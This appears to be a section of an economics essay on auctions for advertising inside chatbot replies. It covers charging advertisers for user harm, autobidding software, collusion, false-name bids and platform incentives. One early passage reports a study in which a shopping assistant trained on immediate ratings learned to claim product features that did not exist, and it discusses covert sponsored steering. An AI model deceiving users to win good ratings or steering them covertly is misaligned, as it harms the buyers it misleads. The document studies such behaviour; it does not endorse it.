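A judge would be unnecessary if the user's own behaviour revealed her loss. Clicks are the obvious candidate, but Turner-Smith and colleagues note that there are no public click records for advertisements inside chatbot replies. People asked to rate click intent barely agreed with one another, scoring about 0.29 on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement. The researchers simulated users instead, and one of the six features they scored was an advertisement's urgency. A phrase like "only two left" may well raise clicks, but it doesn't make the product any more useful to the user.

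In Ai and colleagues' data, people liked an unlabeled advertisement best when it came late in the answer, but said they would be most likely to click on one placed after the answer. When advertisements were labeled, the position after the answer ranked first for both preference and stated likelihood of clicking. Clicks may therefore be least reliable as a measure of users' welfare when advertisements are unlabeled.

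Ratings come closer to what the platform wants to measure, but a persuasive reply can raise them directly. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a small shopping assistant, one on simulated customers' ratings at the end of the conversation and the other on ratings given after the customers had learned how the purchase turned out. In a test, 200 real people rated the assistant before and after learning whether the product they had bought met their requirement.

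| Assistant trained on | Rating at first (out of 5) | Rating afterwards | True utility | Buyers with regrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

True utility was −1 for a product that lacked the required feature, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. A charge that relied on the first ratings would have treated the two assistants as equally good. The first assistant had learned to claim features that products didn't have, which pleased people until they found out. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports a related weakness, with people rating more sycophantic advisers as less manipulative.

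Later outcomes are clearly the best of the six measures, but Liang and colleagues tested them in an easy case. Buyers learned one checkable fact, such as whether a television had 8K resolution, but not whether a better television existed. People who didn't buy anything received no information. On a real platform, the evidence would also arrive after the auction, so the platform would have to predict it or settle payment later.

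### Paying advertisers for what they know

Advertisers may know more about the user's needs than the platform does. The robot's maker, for example, has records of which customers returned their robots. In *Data-Driven Mechanism Design*, Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues (2024) ask whether an auction can get advertisers to report both this information and their preferences honestly.

In their main example, the outcome is a number $x$, the right answer is an unknown $\omega$, and advertiser $i$ wants the outcome to exceed the right answer by $\theta_i$, its bias. Its payoff is $-(x - \omega - \theta_i)^2$. With two advertisers, the total payoff is highest when the outcome equals the best estimate of $\omega$ from their combined information plus the average of their biases. The researchers prove that no payments calculated from reports alone can make it optimal here for advertisers to report both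 their biases and their information honestly, because the payments that prevent lies about bias don't match those that prevent lies about information.

Their solution is to settle the bill later. The auction chooses the reply from the advertisers' reports, waits for evidence about $\omega$, such as clicks or follow-up questions, and then uses that evidence to calculate how much each advertiser helped or hurt the others. Advertiser 1's expected payment is

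$$\frac{(\theta_1 - \theta_2)^2}{4} - (m_{12} - m_2)^2,$$

where $m_2$ is the best estimate of $\omega$ from advertiser 2's information and $m_{12}$ is the best estimate from both. The first part charges advertiser 1 for bias, and the second pays it for information.

Suppose the chatbot has to say how much a cat owner needs to spend, in hundreds of dollars. Advertiser 2's information suggests 3, and advertiser 1's data raise the estimate to 4. Advertiser 2 wants the chatbot to give the right answer, but advertiser 1 wants a figure 4 above it. Advertiser 1 is charged 4 for its bias and credited 1 for its information, so it owes 3. The chatbot tells the user to spend $600 instead of $400.

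The charge for bias is based only on how the advertisers compare with each other. If both want the figure to be 4 too high, neither pays anything for bias, the chatbot's answer is $800, and advertiser 1 still earns 1. The total therefore needs a separate term for the user. For chatbots, Bergemann and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and mention that the platform could instead include its own reward, which may depend on $\omega$. That reward could serve as the user's term, calculated once $\omega$ is known.

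Truthful has a weaker meaning in this mechanism: honesty is each advertiser's best policy provided that the others are honest too. This holds under any of three conditions:

- The platform eventually observes $\omega$ exactly.
- The platform's estimate of $\omega$ is right on average, and payoffs are linear in $\omega$.
- The estimate approaches the truth as data accumulate, and payoffs and beliefs change smoothly. Honesty is then only approximately optimal, but the gain from lying shrinks towards zero.

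The scheme can fail if the platform doesn't know what would have happened with a different advertisement. In the earlier example, the robot's maker earns $4 a click and has a 2% chance of a click, while its rival earns $3 and has a 4% chance. If each reports its own click rate and the winner pays its rival's value per click, the robot's maker can exaggerate its rate, win the space, pay $3 a click and keep $1. It should pay the 12 cents per appearance that the rival would have earned on average, or $6 a click, but the platform can't calculate that without knowing the click rate of an advertisement the user never saw. It could learn the rate from other auctions or by sometimes showing the rival at random. The user's loss is similarly hard to measure, because nobody sees how she would have got on with the corded machine.

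### When the user never finds out

Later outcomes reveal much less about credence goods, such as medical and financial advice, because the buyer sees what happened but not what would have happened otherwise.

Suppose 70% of tired people feel better within a month whatever they take. A useless supplement would then have many satisfied customers, good ratings and few returns. A platform could learn more than any single buyer by showing the advertisement to a random group and comparing their health with everyone else's. But distinguishing a 70% recovery rate from a 65% one would take about 1,400 people in each group, and the platform would need health information that people may not want to share.

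Losses on investments can be even harder to measure. Suppose a fund trails the market by an average of 1 percentage point a year, but luck typically moves its yearly result by 6 points in either direction. Separating the shortfall from luck would take roughly (2 × 6 / 1)² = 144 years of results. Asking more customers wouldn't help, because they all own the same fund and share its luck. But if the shortfall comes from fees, an expert can find it in the fund's documents before anyone buys.

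So for these goods, judging the evidence for a product before the sale is probably better than measuring satisfaction afterwards. Bergemann and colleagues' mechanism doesn't help much here either, because $\omega$ never becomes known and satisfaction is a biased guide to it. A charge based on returns and complaints would penalize makers of bad vacuums but not sellers of useless supplements. That could push steering towards health and finance, where OpenAI has already begun accepting some advertisers.

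### When a rough charge beats none

Defenders of payments can reply that auctions already rely on estimates. Search engines rank advertisements by estimated click rates, and leaving out the user amounts to estimating her loss at zero, which is often a bad estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that a VCG auction with slightly wrong values loses only a little welfare. Their welfare measure covers advertisers and the platform, but similar reasoning applies to a user term. At a user weight of 1, if the platform's estimate is off by at most $\varepsilon$ dollars for every reply, the chosen reply's true total welfare is within $2\varepsilon$ of the best possible. In the vacuum example, the cordless model beats the robot by 3, so errors below 1.50 can't put the robot first.

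That guarantee requires the worst error to be small, and advertisers have a reason to look for the worst error. For larger errors, consider a single advertiser that values a sponsored reply at $v$. The user's true loss is $L$, and the platform estimates it at $\hat L$. Without a charge, the reply runs whenever $v$ is positive. With one, it runs only if $v$ exceeds $\hat L$. The charge therefore makes a difference only when $\hat L > v$, and it then raises the total by $L - v$. It beats no charge if

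$$\mathbb{E}\big[L - v \mid \hat L > v\big] > 0,$$

that is, if the sponsored replies it stops would have cost users more, on average, than they were worth to advertisers.

A very rough estimate can pass this test, but one that is right on average can fail it. Suppose the platform estimates a loss of 3 for two products that users ask about separately:

| Product | True loss | Advertiser's value | Total without a charge | Total with a charge of 3 |
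|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless gadget | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 (reply doesn't run) |
| Bad supplement | 6 | 8 | 2 | 2 (reply still runs) |

The average true loss is 3, as the platform estimated, yet the charge stops the harmless reply and lets the harmful one through. The combined total falls from 4 to 2. If the gadget were worth 8 to its maker and the supplement were worth 2, the same charge would stop only the supplement and raise the total by 4. So a rough charge works well when harm has little to do with profit, but badly when the platform underestimates the harm of the most profitable products. The platform can't correct this by charging high bidders more, because the user term must not depend on the bids.

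A platform can check which case it is in by waiving the charge on a small random share of questions. It would then take the questions where the charge would change the reply, and compare how users fared with and without it. This would work for vacuum cleaners, because most people know within a few months whether they bought the wrong one, but it wouldn't work for the supplement.

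## Whether advertisers bid as the truthfulness theorem assumes

Even a charge exactly equal to the user's loss would protect her only if advertisers responded to it. The VCG proof assumes quasilinear bidders, which turn down any reply that would cost them more than it is worth to them. Much of the software that buys online advertising doesn't bid this way. The proof also shows only that a bidder can't gain by lying alone, and advertisers that want the same reply can gain by lying together.

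### Software that aims for an average

Advertisers now rarely choose a bid for each auction. They give a program a goal, such as getting the most sales at an average cost of $20 per sale, and the program bids for them. *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* cites an estimate that advertisers bought over 90% of digital display ads through software in 2025, though not all of that software bids to meet a target average.

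Deng and colleagues study bidders of this kind, called value maximisers. Across many auctions $j$, a value maximiser solves

$$\max \sum_j v_j x_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j (v_j x_j - p_j) \geq 0,$$

where $x_j$ is 1 if it wins auction $j$ and 0 otherwise, $v_j$ is what winning is worth to it and $p_j$ is what it pays. A quasilinear bidder never pays $3 for a click worth $2. A value maximiser will, if it has saved at least a dollar on other clicks. In a truthful auction, its best policy is to multiply all its true values by the same number, which is never below 1. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) points out that a multiplier of 1 always gives the highest profit, but typically not the highest total value.

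Untruthful bidding would do limited damage if advertisements had no effect on users. In each auction, either the bidder with the highest value wins, or the winner has to pay at least that bidder's value to beat it. Since no bidder pays more in total than the value it receives, total welfare is at least half of the best possible.

With user costs, a high payment may only reflect how much harm the advertisements did. Suppose one advertiser has two advertisements to place in separate auctions, without rivals, and the platform charges it exactly what each costs the user:

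| Advertisement | Value to the advertiser | Cost to the user | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| Strong | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Both | 11.1 | 10.9 | 0.2 |

A quasilinear advertiser buys only the strong advertisement, pays 10 and keeps 1. A value maximiser buys both, because their total value of 11.1 exceeds the total price of 10.9, so the profit on the strong advertisement covers the loss on the weak one. To win both, it multiplies its values by at least 9, which raises its bid for the weak advertisement to at least 0.9. Its bid for the strong one rises to at least 99, but the price stays at 10. Welfare is 0.2 instead of 1, although the platform charges for all of the harm.

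This example comes from a family that Deng and colleagues constructed, and more extreme examples in it do worse. If the weak advertisement is worth 0.01 and costs 0.99, and the strong one is worth 101 and costs 100, welfare is 0.02 instead of 1. VCG therefore guarantees no positive fraction of the best possible welfare with these bidders.

That worst case requires a strong advertisement that barely justifies its cost to users. If the strong advertisement in the table cost the user 2 instead of 10, the software would still buy both, but welfare would be 8.2 out of a possible 9.

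In the vacuum example, inflated bids have the same effect as a lower user weight. At a weight of 1, the cordless model wins with a total of 12. If the robot maker's software multiplies its bid of 8 by 1.5, the robot's total rises from 9 to 13 and it wins. Its maker pays 11 for a reply worth 8 to it, which it can afford if it has saved 3 elsewhere, perhaps on questions from people without pets. If every advertiser's software used the same multiplier, the auction would choose the reply that VCG picks when the user weight is divided by that multiplier. Any multiplier above 2 would lower the weight from 1 to below 0.5, where the robot wins.

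### Correcting the charge

Since the software inflates bids, the platform could inflate the user costs too. In the two-advertisement example, multiplying them by 1.05 works. The strong advertisement now costs 10.50, which leaves 0.50 to spare, and the weak one would need 0.845 of subsidy. But the right multiplier depends on the advertiser. Consider another with the same weak advertisement and a strong one worth 101 that costs the user 100:

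| User costs multiplied by | Welfare from the 11-and-10 advertiser | Welfare from the 101-and-100 advertiser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 (buys both) | 0.2 (buys both) |
| 1.005 | 0.2 (buys both) | 1 (buys the strong one) |
| 1.05 | 1 (buys the strong one) | 0 (buys neither) |

Deng and colleagues extend this to a long list of advertisers, each needing a multiplier in a separate range. Any single multiplier suits at most one of them, so a global correction has no guarantee either.

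More tailored corrections do have proven guarantees. A platform that sets a multiplier for each auction can secure at least half of the best welfare. The rule blocks every advertisement if none is worth its cost to the user. Otherwise, it raises the best advertisement's charge to the midpoint between its user cost and its value, which is 10.50 for the strong advertisement above. It then scales up the other advertisements' costs by the same factor. A platform that sets a multiplier for each bidder can secure at least a quarter of the best welfare.

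Both versions require the platform to know what the advertisements are worth to advertisers, which is what the auction was meant to reveal. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a real system may lack this information. If the platform used past bids instead, advertisers would have a reason to bid below their true values. For example, if it calculated the midpoint from an earlier bid, an advertiser that had bid 10.20 instead of 11 would pay 10.10 from then on instead of 10.50.

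### ChatGPT's move to average cost targets

In November 2026, OpenAI moved ChatGPT's advertisers closer to this model. *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT Ads Bidding Options* (Schwartz, 2026) reproduces the main points of OpenAI's email to them. Since November 9, advertisers can set a target for a new campaign's average cost per click or per conversion, such as a purchase. These targets replace maximum bids, which OpenAI will fully retire on January 1, 2027. For a click campaign, OpenAI's software bids to get as many clicks as possible from the budget, and it may bid above or below the target in any auction.

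The match with the theory is close. If an advertiser treats all clicks as equally good and sets a target average of $3 per click, software that maximises clicks within that target behaves like a value maximiser that values each click at $3. After buying nine clicks at $2 each, the software can pay $12 for a tenth and still average $3. Under a maximum bid of $3, the advertiser would never have bought that tenth click.

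Another option has no cost target. OpenAI's *Maximize Results Bid Strategy* describes software that seeks the most results for a budget, without promising any particular cost. Only the budget limits how far this software can overbid. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads makes automated bidding the default in new ad groups*, reported in August that OpenAI preselects this option for eligible advertisers.

However, OpenAI aims for the targets but doesn't guarantee them, and advertisers in conversion campaigns still pay per click, according to OpenAI's *Conversion optimized campaigns*. More importantly, OpenAI hasn't announced a charge in dollars for harm to users, so this software has no such charge to weaken yet. The result matters more for anyone who proposes one, because it would now apply to bidders that respond to averages.

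OpenAI may be better placed than most auctioneers to correct for this, because it sets the bids itself and knows how much its software inflates them. In Deng and colleagues' single-advertiser case, the cost multiplier that gives the best outcome equals the bid multiplier the software reaches. Both are 1.1 for the 11-and-10 advertiser.

Advertisers who care about profit also have some reason to restrict the software. If the 11-and-10 advertiser demanded 5% more value than it spent, its software could no longer afford the weak advertisement, and its profit would rise from 0.2 to 1. But the advertiser would have to notice the problem, which doesn't show up in an average. OpenAI also discouraged strict targets in its email, advising advertisers to base targets on their recent costs and warning that restrictive ones can leave budget unspent.

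### Two brands that want the same reply

Collusion can defeat the charge even if every advertiser cares only about profit. Suppose two brands would each gain 3 from a reply that promotes them both, but that reply would leave the user 10 worse off than the unsponsored one. The platform knows the user's loss and gives it full weight. If both brands report honestly, their combined gain of 6 is less than the user's loss of 10, so the unsponsored reply wins.

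| Brand 1 reports | Brand 2 reports | Reply | Brand 1 pays | Brand 2 pays | Brands' net gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | Unsponsored | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 11 | 3 | Joint | 7 | 0 | −4 and 3 |
| 11 | 11 | Joint | 0 | 0 | 3 and 3 |

A brand that lies alone pays 10 − 3 = 7, the part of the user's loss that its partner's report doesn't cover, for a reply worth only 3 to it. When both lie, neither pays anything, because the joint reply would still win by 11 to 10 if either brand were absent. The same happens with the airline and the resort promoting Hawaii. The user loses 10, the brands gain 6 between them and the platform earns nothing.

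This is consistent with the theorem. If brand 2 reports 11, brand 1 can report its true value of 3 and still get the joint reply free, so honesty is as good for brand 1 as any other report, but no better. If brand 1 went back to reporting 3, its partner would have to pay 7 and brand 1 would gain nothing.

MOSAIC's charge for moving away from the reference model fails in the same way. Suppose the reference model gives the joint reply 1% of the time and $\tau$ is 1. If both brands honestly report 3, the reply's probability rises to 80% and each pays about 0.97. If both report 20 instead, the reply is practically certain and their payments are practically zero. The truthfulness proof by Soumalias and colleagues covers only an advertiser who lies alone, so it doesn't rule out two advertisers agreeing to exaggerate.

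Green and Laffont (1979), in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, proved that no mechanism for a shared yes-or-no decision can always choose efficiently, make honesty optimal for each individual and also resist lies by groups of any given size from two up. In their example, three people value a project at −3, 1 and 1. If everyone reports honestly, the project is rejected because the values sum to less than zero. If the two supporters each report 3 instead, the project goes ahead and they pay nothing.

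They also point out that colluding is risky. If the opponent had reported −5, the project would still have gone ahead, but each supporter would have paid 2 for something worth 1. Likewise, if the platform estimated the user's loss at 15 instead of 10, two brands that each reported 11 would pay 4 for a reply worth 3. A platform could therefore discourage collusion by keeping its estimates secret. But brands can learn the estimates from repeated auctions. They can also report 100 each, which would leave them worse off only if the estimated loss were between 103 and 200.

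Green and Laffont also show that, under their assumptions, colluding becomes less worthwhile as the number of participants grows. In a large enough population, small groups are very unlikely to gain much per member. An auction over one chatbot reply may attract only a handful of bidders, so this result offers little reassurance there.

### One company under two names

A single brand can run the same scheme by opening a second account. Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* gives an example with two radio licences. One bidder will pay $2 billion for the pair and has no use for a single licence. A rival values each licence at $0.5 billion, so it should lose. But if it enters under two names and bids $2 billion for one licence under each, it wins both for nothing. The paper shows that this can't happen when every bidder treats the items as substitutes. The user in the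 two-brand example is more like the bidder that needs both licences, because the brands together have to outweigh her whole loss.

An advertiser can gain by bidding under false names even when every value it reports is true. In the earlier Hawaii example, an airline and a resort each gained 6 from a reply that left the user 5 worse off, and neither paid anything. If one company owned both, it would value the reply at 12 and pay 5, so it would do better to bid as two companies and pay nothing.

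Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2004), in *The effect of false-name bids in combinatorial auctions*, showed that bidders can profit from bidding under invented identities when VCG is used to sell bundles of items, and that no auction for bundles can rule this out while always finding the most valuable outcome. Their earlier paper, *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (2000), presented an auction that keeps bidders honest even if they can invent identities, but it doesn't always find the most valuable outcome.

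Checking company registrations and payment details would stop the crudest cases. Harder cases include a manufacturer with four real brands, and a retailer and a supplier that both profit from the same sale.

### Bidding agents and repeated auctions

A firm that bids for several advertisers can coordinate their bids without the advertisers talking to each other. Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S.* reports that companies such as Adobe, Criteo and Pacvue handle budgets and bids for ChatGPT advertisers, while OpenAI decides which ads to deliver. One company may therefore see and control competing bids, though this isn't evidence of collusion.

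Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Coordination of Value-Maximizing Bidders*, analysed what such an agent could gain in repeated second-price auctions. In their scheme, only the group member with the highest value bids in each round. With four members, and with values and outside bids spread evenly between 0 and 1, each member's profit rises by at least 1/24 per round on average. Guan and colleagues also prove that, for a common family of bidding programs, the group's total value is at least as high in the long run as when its members bid separately.

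For a single advertising space, this kind of collusion mostly costs the platform money. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) finds that colluders in a VCG auction for separate items bid their true values or zero, and don't win more items than they would by bidding honestly. For the space below ChatGPT's answer, suppose again that the robot advertisement is worth 2 to its maker and the cordless one 1.25. If the auction ignores the user, an agreement could cut the robot maker's price from 1.25 to zero without changing which advertisement appears. If the auction charges the robot's maker for the user's full loss of 2.25, the maker can't profit from winning, because the charge exceeds the advertisement's value and no partner's bid can offset it.

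That conclusion applies to bidders that maximise profit. Value maximisers would spend the savings from coordination on more advertisements. A lower price in one auction lets the software bid higher in another, where it may pay a user charge that exceeds the advertisement's value. Coordination can therefore make the averaging problem worse.

The outcome may not stabilize either. Guan and colleagues cite earlier work in which bidding programs that kept reacting to one another fell into cycles. The protection a user charge gives could then vary from week to week without anyone changing a setting.

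Guan and colleagues also note that researchers have observed coordinated bidding in online advertising auctions. No one knows how common it would be in auctions over chatbot replies, but the gains would be larger there because two brands can share the whole benefit of a reply and pay nothing for it.

### Defences against collusion

Each of these defences would stop the two brands from profiting by the joint reply, but each has a cost.

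| Defence | Effect on the two brands | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Treat known partners as one bidder | They would have to pay 10 for a reply worth 6 to them | The platform has to know who is colluding |
| Cap every report below 7 | Each would have to pay more than 3 | The cap also binds honest advertisers, and a third colluder can defeat it |
| Make winners pay their own bids | Reports of 11 would cost them 22 in total | Honest bidding is no longer optimal |
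| Set a fixed price of 5 per brand for the joint reply | Each would refuse | Some worthwhile replies lose |
| Ban replies that cost the user more than a set amount | No bid can buy the reply | The platform needs a good estimate of the loss |

As a defence, Green and Laffont suggest treating partners as one bidder, which restores honest reporting if the platform identifies the groups correctly. But if the platform wrongly treated the two vacuum makers as partners in the auction that ignores the user, the price of the robot reply would fall from 5 to zero, because no outside bidder would remain.

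The scheme works because advertisers don't have to pay what they bid, so it would fail if they did. *Bidder collusion* (2006) similarly finds that in single-object auctions, a cartel that can't control its members' bids can eliminate all competition among them under second-price rules but not under first-price rules. However, charging advertisers their own bids would require the platform to give up honest bidding.

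A platform that insists on a mechanism no group can manipulate has almost no option but fixed prices. *Robustly Coalition-Proof Incentive Mechanisms for Public Good Provision are Voting Mechanisms* (Bierbrauer and Hellwig, 2015) shows that payments can then depend only on the outcome, so participants can only vote on it. A vote can't reflect how much the outcome is worth to each participant. If the joint reply were worth 9 to one brand and 2 to the other, their total of 11 would justify the user's loss of 10, but the second brand would refuse to pay a fixed price of 5.

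A ban seems the most dependable of the five. Inflated bids, secret partners and second accounts all work by making the advertisers' side of the total look larger, but neither a ban nor a rule that keeps payments out of the answer compares the two sides. Doubts about whether advertisers bid as the theorem assumes are therefore a good reason to rely less on charges, at least for serious harm.

### Honest bids for false claims

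The theorem doesn't cover what an advertiser tells the platform about its product. Suppose the robot's maker bids its true value of 8 but falsely claims that the robot copes well with cat hair. If the platform believes this and raises its estimate of the reply's worth to the user from 1 to 6, the robot's total becomes 14 and beats the cordless model's 12. The maker pays 12 − 6 = 6 and gains 2, whereas an honest description would have gained it nothing. The user still gets a reply worth 1. Keeping the user term independent of the bids doesn't prevent this, because the maker bid truthfully and misled the platform only about the product.

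Platforms' usual defence is to review ads before publishing them. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the company has to review every ad before it can appear, which typically takes only a few minutes. That may be long enough to catch a prohibited product or an obviously fraudulent link, but not to test a vacuum on cat hair. A platform that ran such tests would have to pass on the cost or carry fewer small advertisers.

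The audits that Parker and colleagues propose would punish false claims later. However, their results assume quasilinear bidders, and fines have the same problem as charges when software does the bidding. Software that bids according to the price of clicks won't respond to a fine that arrives months afterwards unless the advertiser changes its target. Even if the software counted expected fines, a value maximiser whose fines equalled the user's losses would still buy both advertisements in the example above, because its average would still meet its target.

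False identities weaken fines further, since a company that has defrauded people can abandon its account and open another. One answer is to collect the money in advance. Parker and colleagues describe proposals in which speakers put down a deposit that they lose if an adjudicator later rules against them. The deposit remains even if the company abandons its account, and it makes extra accounts expensive. But it ties up the funds of honest small companies, and it works only if the adjudicator can tell which claims are false.

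## Whether the platform will give users' welfare enough weight

Deposits, fines and user charges give advertisers a reason to behave well, but VCG gives the platform none. The platform picks the weight on users' welfare, estimates the user's loss, runs the auction in private and keeps the money. The proof of truthfulness holds for any weight the platform fixes in advance, including zero.

### The most profitable weight

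The user weight in the vacuum auction affects the price as well as the choice of reply.

| User weight | Winning reply | User gets | Platform earns | Winner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B (robot) | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.49 | B (robot) | 1 | 7.94 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | C (cordless) | 7 | 4.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | C (cordless) | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 1.6 | C (cordless) | 7 | 4.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | A (unsponsored) | 10 | 0 | – |

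The platform earns most when it sets the weight on the user's welfare just below 0.5, where the robot still wins. At 0.49, the robot's maker pays 5 for displacing its rival and another 2.94 for the harm to the user. The user gets the same bad advice as she would if her welfare had no weight, and she receives none of the money. She would prefer a weight above 5/3, at which the platform earns nothing.

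When the winning reply is worse for the user than the runner-up, a higher weight on users' welfare increases what the winner pays, much as a higher minimum price would. A platform that wants revenue will therefore raise the weight until just before that reply would lose. That point can be quite high. If the cordless model were worth 9 to its maker instead of 5, it would win at every weight below 3, and revenue would peak just short of 3. So a platform seeking profit won't always choose a low weight, but it has no particular reason to choose the right one.

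The platform also has to pick the weight before it sees the bids. If it looked first, it could set the weight so that the robot barely wins, and the robot's maker would pay almost its whole bid. The maker would then do better to report slightly more than 5 instead of 8, so honest bidding would no longer be optimal.

### Cheating that bidders can't detect

The platform might not follow the rules it announced. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, study an auctioneer who communicates with each bidder privately and cheats whenever that is profitable and no bidder can tell. They call a departure from the rules "safe" if everything each bidder sees still has an innocent explanation. For example, someone who bids $100 in a second-price auction and is charged $99 can't rule out that somebody else bid $99. They quote a Connecticut auctioneer who charged a trusting elderly customer his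 full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was considerably lower.

An auction is credible if the auctioneer never gains from a safe departure. For the sale of one object, under standard assumptions about bidders' values, Akbarpour and Li prove that a revenue-maximising auction can have at most two of three properties:

| Auction | Each bidder bids only once | Honest bidding is always optimal | Credible |
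|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so the auctioneer can't inflate the price. In an ascending auction, the auctioneer could invent a rival bid, but the real bidder might drop out. A sealed auction with honest bidding has neither protection, because the winner's price must depend on the other bids, which only the auctioneer sees. Publishing all the bids would prevent this, but advertisers usually want theirs kept private. An ascending auction takes several rounds, and Akbarpour and Li note that some internet advertising auctions have only milliseconds to run.

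A user term gives the platform another number to misreport. At a weight of 1, the cordless model's maker pays 3 because the user's value falls from 10 to 7. If the platform claimed that the unsponsored reply was worth 11.90 to her, it could charge the maker 4.90 instead, and an advertiser that didn't know the platform's estimates couldn't object. Switching to first-price rules may not solve this problem. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that even the optimal first-price auction stops being credible when the seller has private information about its own cost. A secret estimate of harm to users is similar to a private cost, though the paper's result doesn't deal with chatbots.

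Credibility in this sense protects bidders but not users. Suppose the platform announces a weight of 1 on users' welfare but secretly uses 0. The robot wins, and the platform earns 5 instead of 3. The cordless model's maker sees only that it lost, which could also have happened under the announced weight if the robot's maker had bid more than 11. The robot's maker knows it bid only 8, so it could detect the cheating if it knew the platform's estimates, but it has gained 3 and has no reason to complain.

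### Google's experiments on users who stop clicking

On the optimistic view, platforms don't need outside discipline because users who get bad advice will leave. The best evidence comes from Google's search ads, where engineers studied "ads blindness", the tendency of people who have seen poor ads to stop clicking on them.

The difficulty was separating this learning from the immediate effect of a change. If one group of users sees more advertisements than another for three months, its clicks will differ for both reasons. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe two solutions in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. In the first, both groups see identical pages after the test ends, so any remaining difference in clicks must come from what people learned during it. The second gives results during the test. Each day, Google shows the changed page to a new random set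 of users who have almost always seen the ordinary one, and compares them with users who have seen the changed page all along.

After each of ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, at a similar rate each time. According to *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the paper Hohnhold and colleagues were summarising, this willingness depended on the quality of the advertisements people had already seen or clicked, measured by their relevance and by the pages they led to.

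Google acted on these results. In 2011 it changed the formula that ranks search advertisements to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. Over two years, it also cut the number of advertisements on mobile search by about half, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. Stourm and Bax add that the cut substantially reduced revenue at first, and that click-through rates then rose by up to 4% within ten weeks. A 4% rise is small beside a 50% cut, so the removed advertisements had probably earned much less than average.

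Audiences in other media react similarly. *Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads* used three natural experiments with 10 million visitors to Yahoo's front page. Traffic, searches and clicks fell by up to 6% among people who had seen intrusive advertisements, and the reduction lasted more than sixty days. Stourm and Bax also cite a study of television in which a popular network lost 25% of its audience with 10% more advertising time.

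These results show that a platform with good measurements can find it profitable to treat users better. But all three concern advertisements that people could recognise. A searcher who lands on a useless page can ignore the next advertisement, but the buyer of the robot could respond only by trusting the whole chatbot less. Her loss of trust would hurt the platform more than ads blindness hurts a search engine, but only if she worked out what had happened.

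A rough calculation suggests how much weight this gives her. OpenAI reported on August 31, 2026 that ChatGPT's advertisements were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to *Monetizing Intelligence*. If 100 million people saw them, each person would bring in $10 a year. Suppose that one in ten users whom the chatbot steers to the robot leaves as a result, and that each would otherwise have stayed another year. The platform then loses an average of $1 for every $9 that users lose, which is equivalent to a user weight of 0.11. Each user's future business would have to be worth $45 to raise the weight to 0.5, where the robot stops winning.

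### Models of advertising and subscriptions

Subscriptions could make users worth that much. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, model a chatbot that decides for each question whether to include advertising. Replies without it build up good experience, which makes people more likely to stay and eventually subscribe, whereas advertising makes them more likely to leave. The chatbot should include advertising only if

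$$\Pr(\text{user engages}) \times R \;>\; \beta\,\big(V_{\text{free}} - V_{\text{ad}}\big),$$

where $R$ is the advertising revenue if she engages with the reply, $\beta$ discounts future income, and $V_{\text{free}}$ and $V_{\text{ad}}$ are what the platform can expect to earn from her later after each kind of reply.

Suppose an advertisement earns 3 cents on average. If leaving it out raises the chance that a user stays by 0.1 percentage points, and her future business is worth $20, the platform gains only 2 cents by leaving it out, so it shows the advertisement. If a good rival chatbot doubles the effect to 0.2 percentage points, the gain is 4 cents and the platform leaves the advertisement out. Zhang and colleagues find the same effect of competition in their model. In their simulations, platforms with a lot of advertising earned more at first, but they lost users and were slower to gain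 subscribers, and dropping the advertisements later didn't fully repair the damage.

The result depends on users noticing the advertising. If a sponsored recommendation looks like an ordinary answer, it may build up as much goodwill as one. The right side of the inequality is then close to zero, and the platform should nearly always take the money. The model therefore gives good reason to expect restraint with visible advertisements, but little reason to expect it with covert steering. It also gives the platform an incentive to annoy free users into paying, because exposure to advertising lowers the amount of good experience they need before they subscribe.

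*Monetizing Intelligence* asks what would happen if a law limited advertising on a platform with no competitors. A simplified version with a single free plan shows the main trade-off. Let $\alpha$ be the amount of advertising, from 0 to 1, and let $q$ be the quality of the chatbot. Advertising revenue is $\alpha q$ and quality costs $q^2/2$, so the platform supplies $q = \alpha$. If advertising at full strength spoils 80% of the service, the user gets $\alpha(1 - 0.8\alpha)$. Multiplying quality and her benefit by 100 gives:

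| Advertising allowed | Quality supplied | Share of quality left after advertising | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no cap) | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| 62.5% | 62.5 | 50% | 31.25 |
| 25% | 25 | 80% | 20 |
| 0% (ban) | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Any advertising cap between 25% and 100% makes the user better off than no cap. A cap below 25% makes her worse off, because the platform no longer earns enough to pay for a good model. If full advertising spoiled less than half of the service, every cap would make her worse off.

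In the full model, which includes subscribers, a moderate cap can help them too. When cheaper plans improve, subscribers have a better alternative, so the platform has to offer them a better deal. Without a cap, advertising can make the middle plans worse, which lets the platform charge more for an unchanged ad-free plan. The people who gain from advertising are among those who value the chatbot least. If people's valuations were spread evenly, a platform that relied on subscriptions alone would offer nothing useful to the half who valued the chatbot least.

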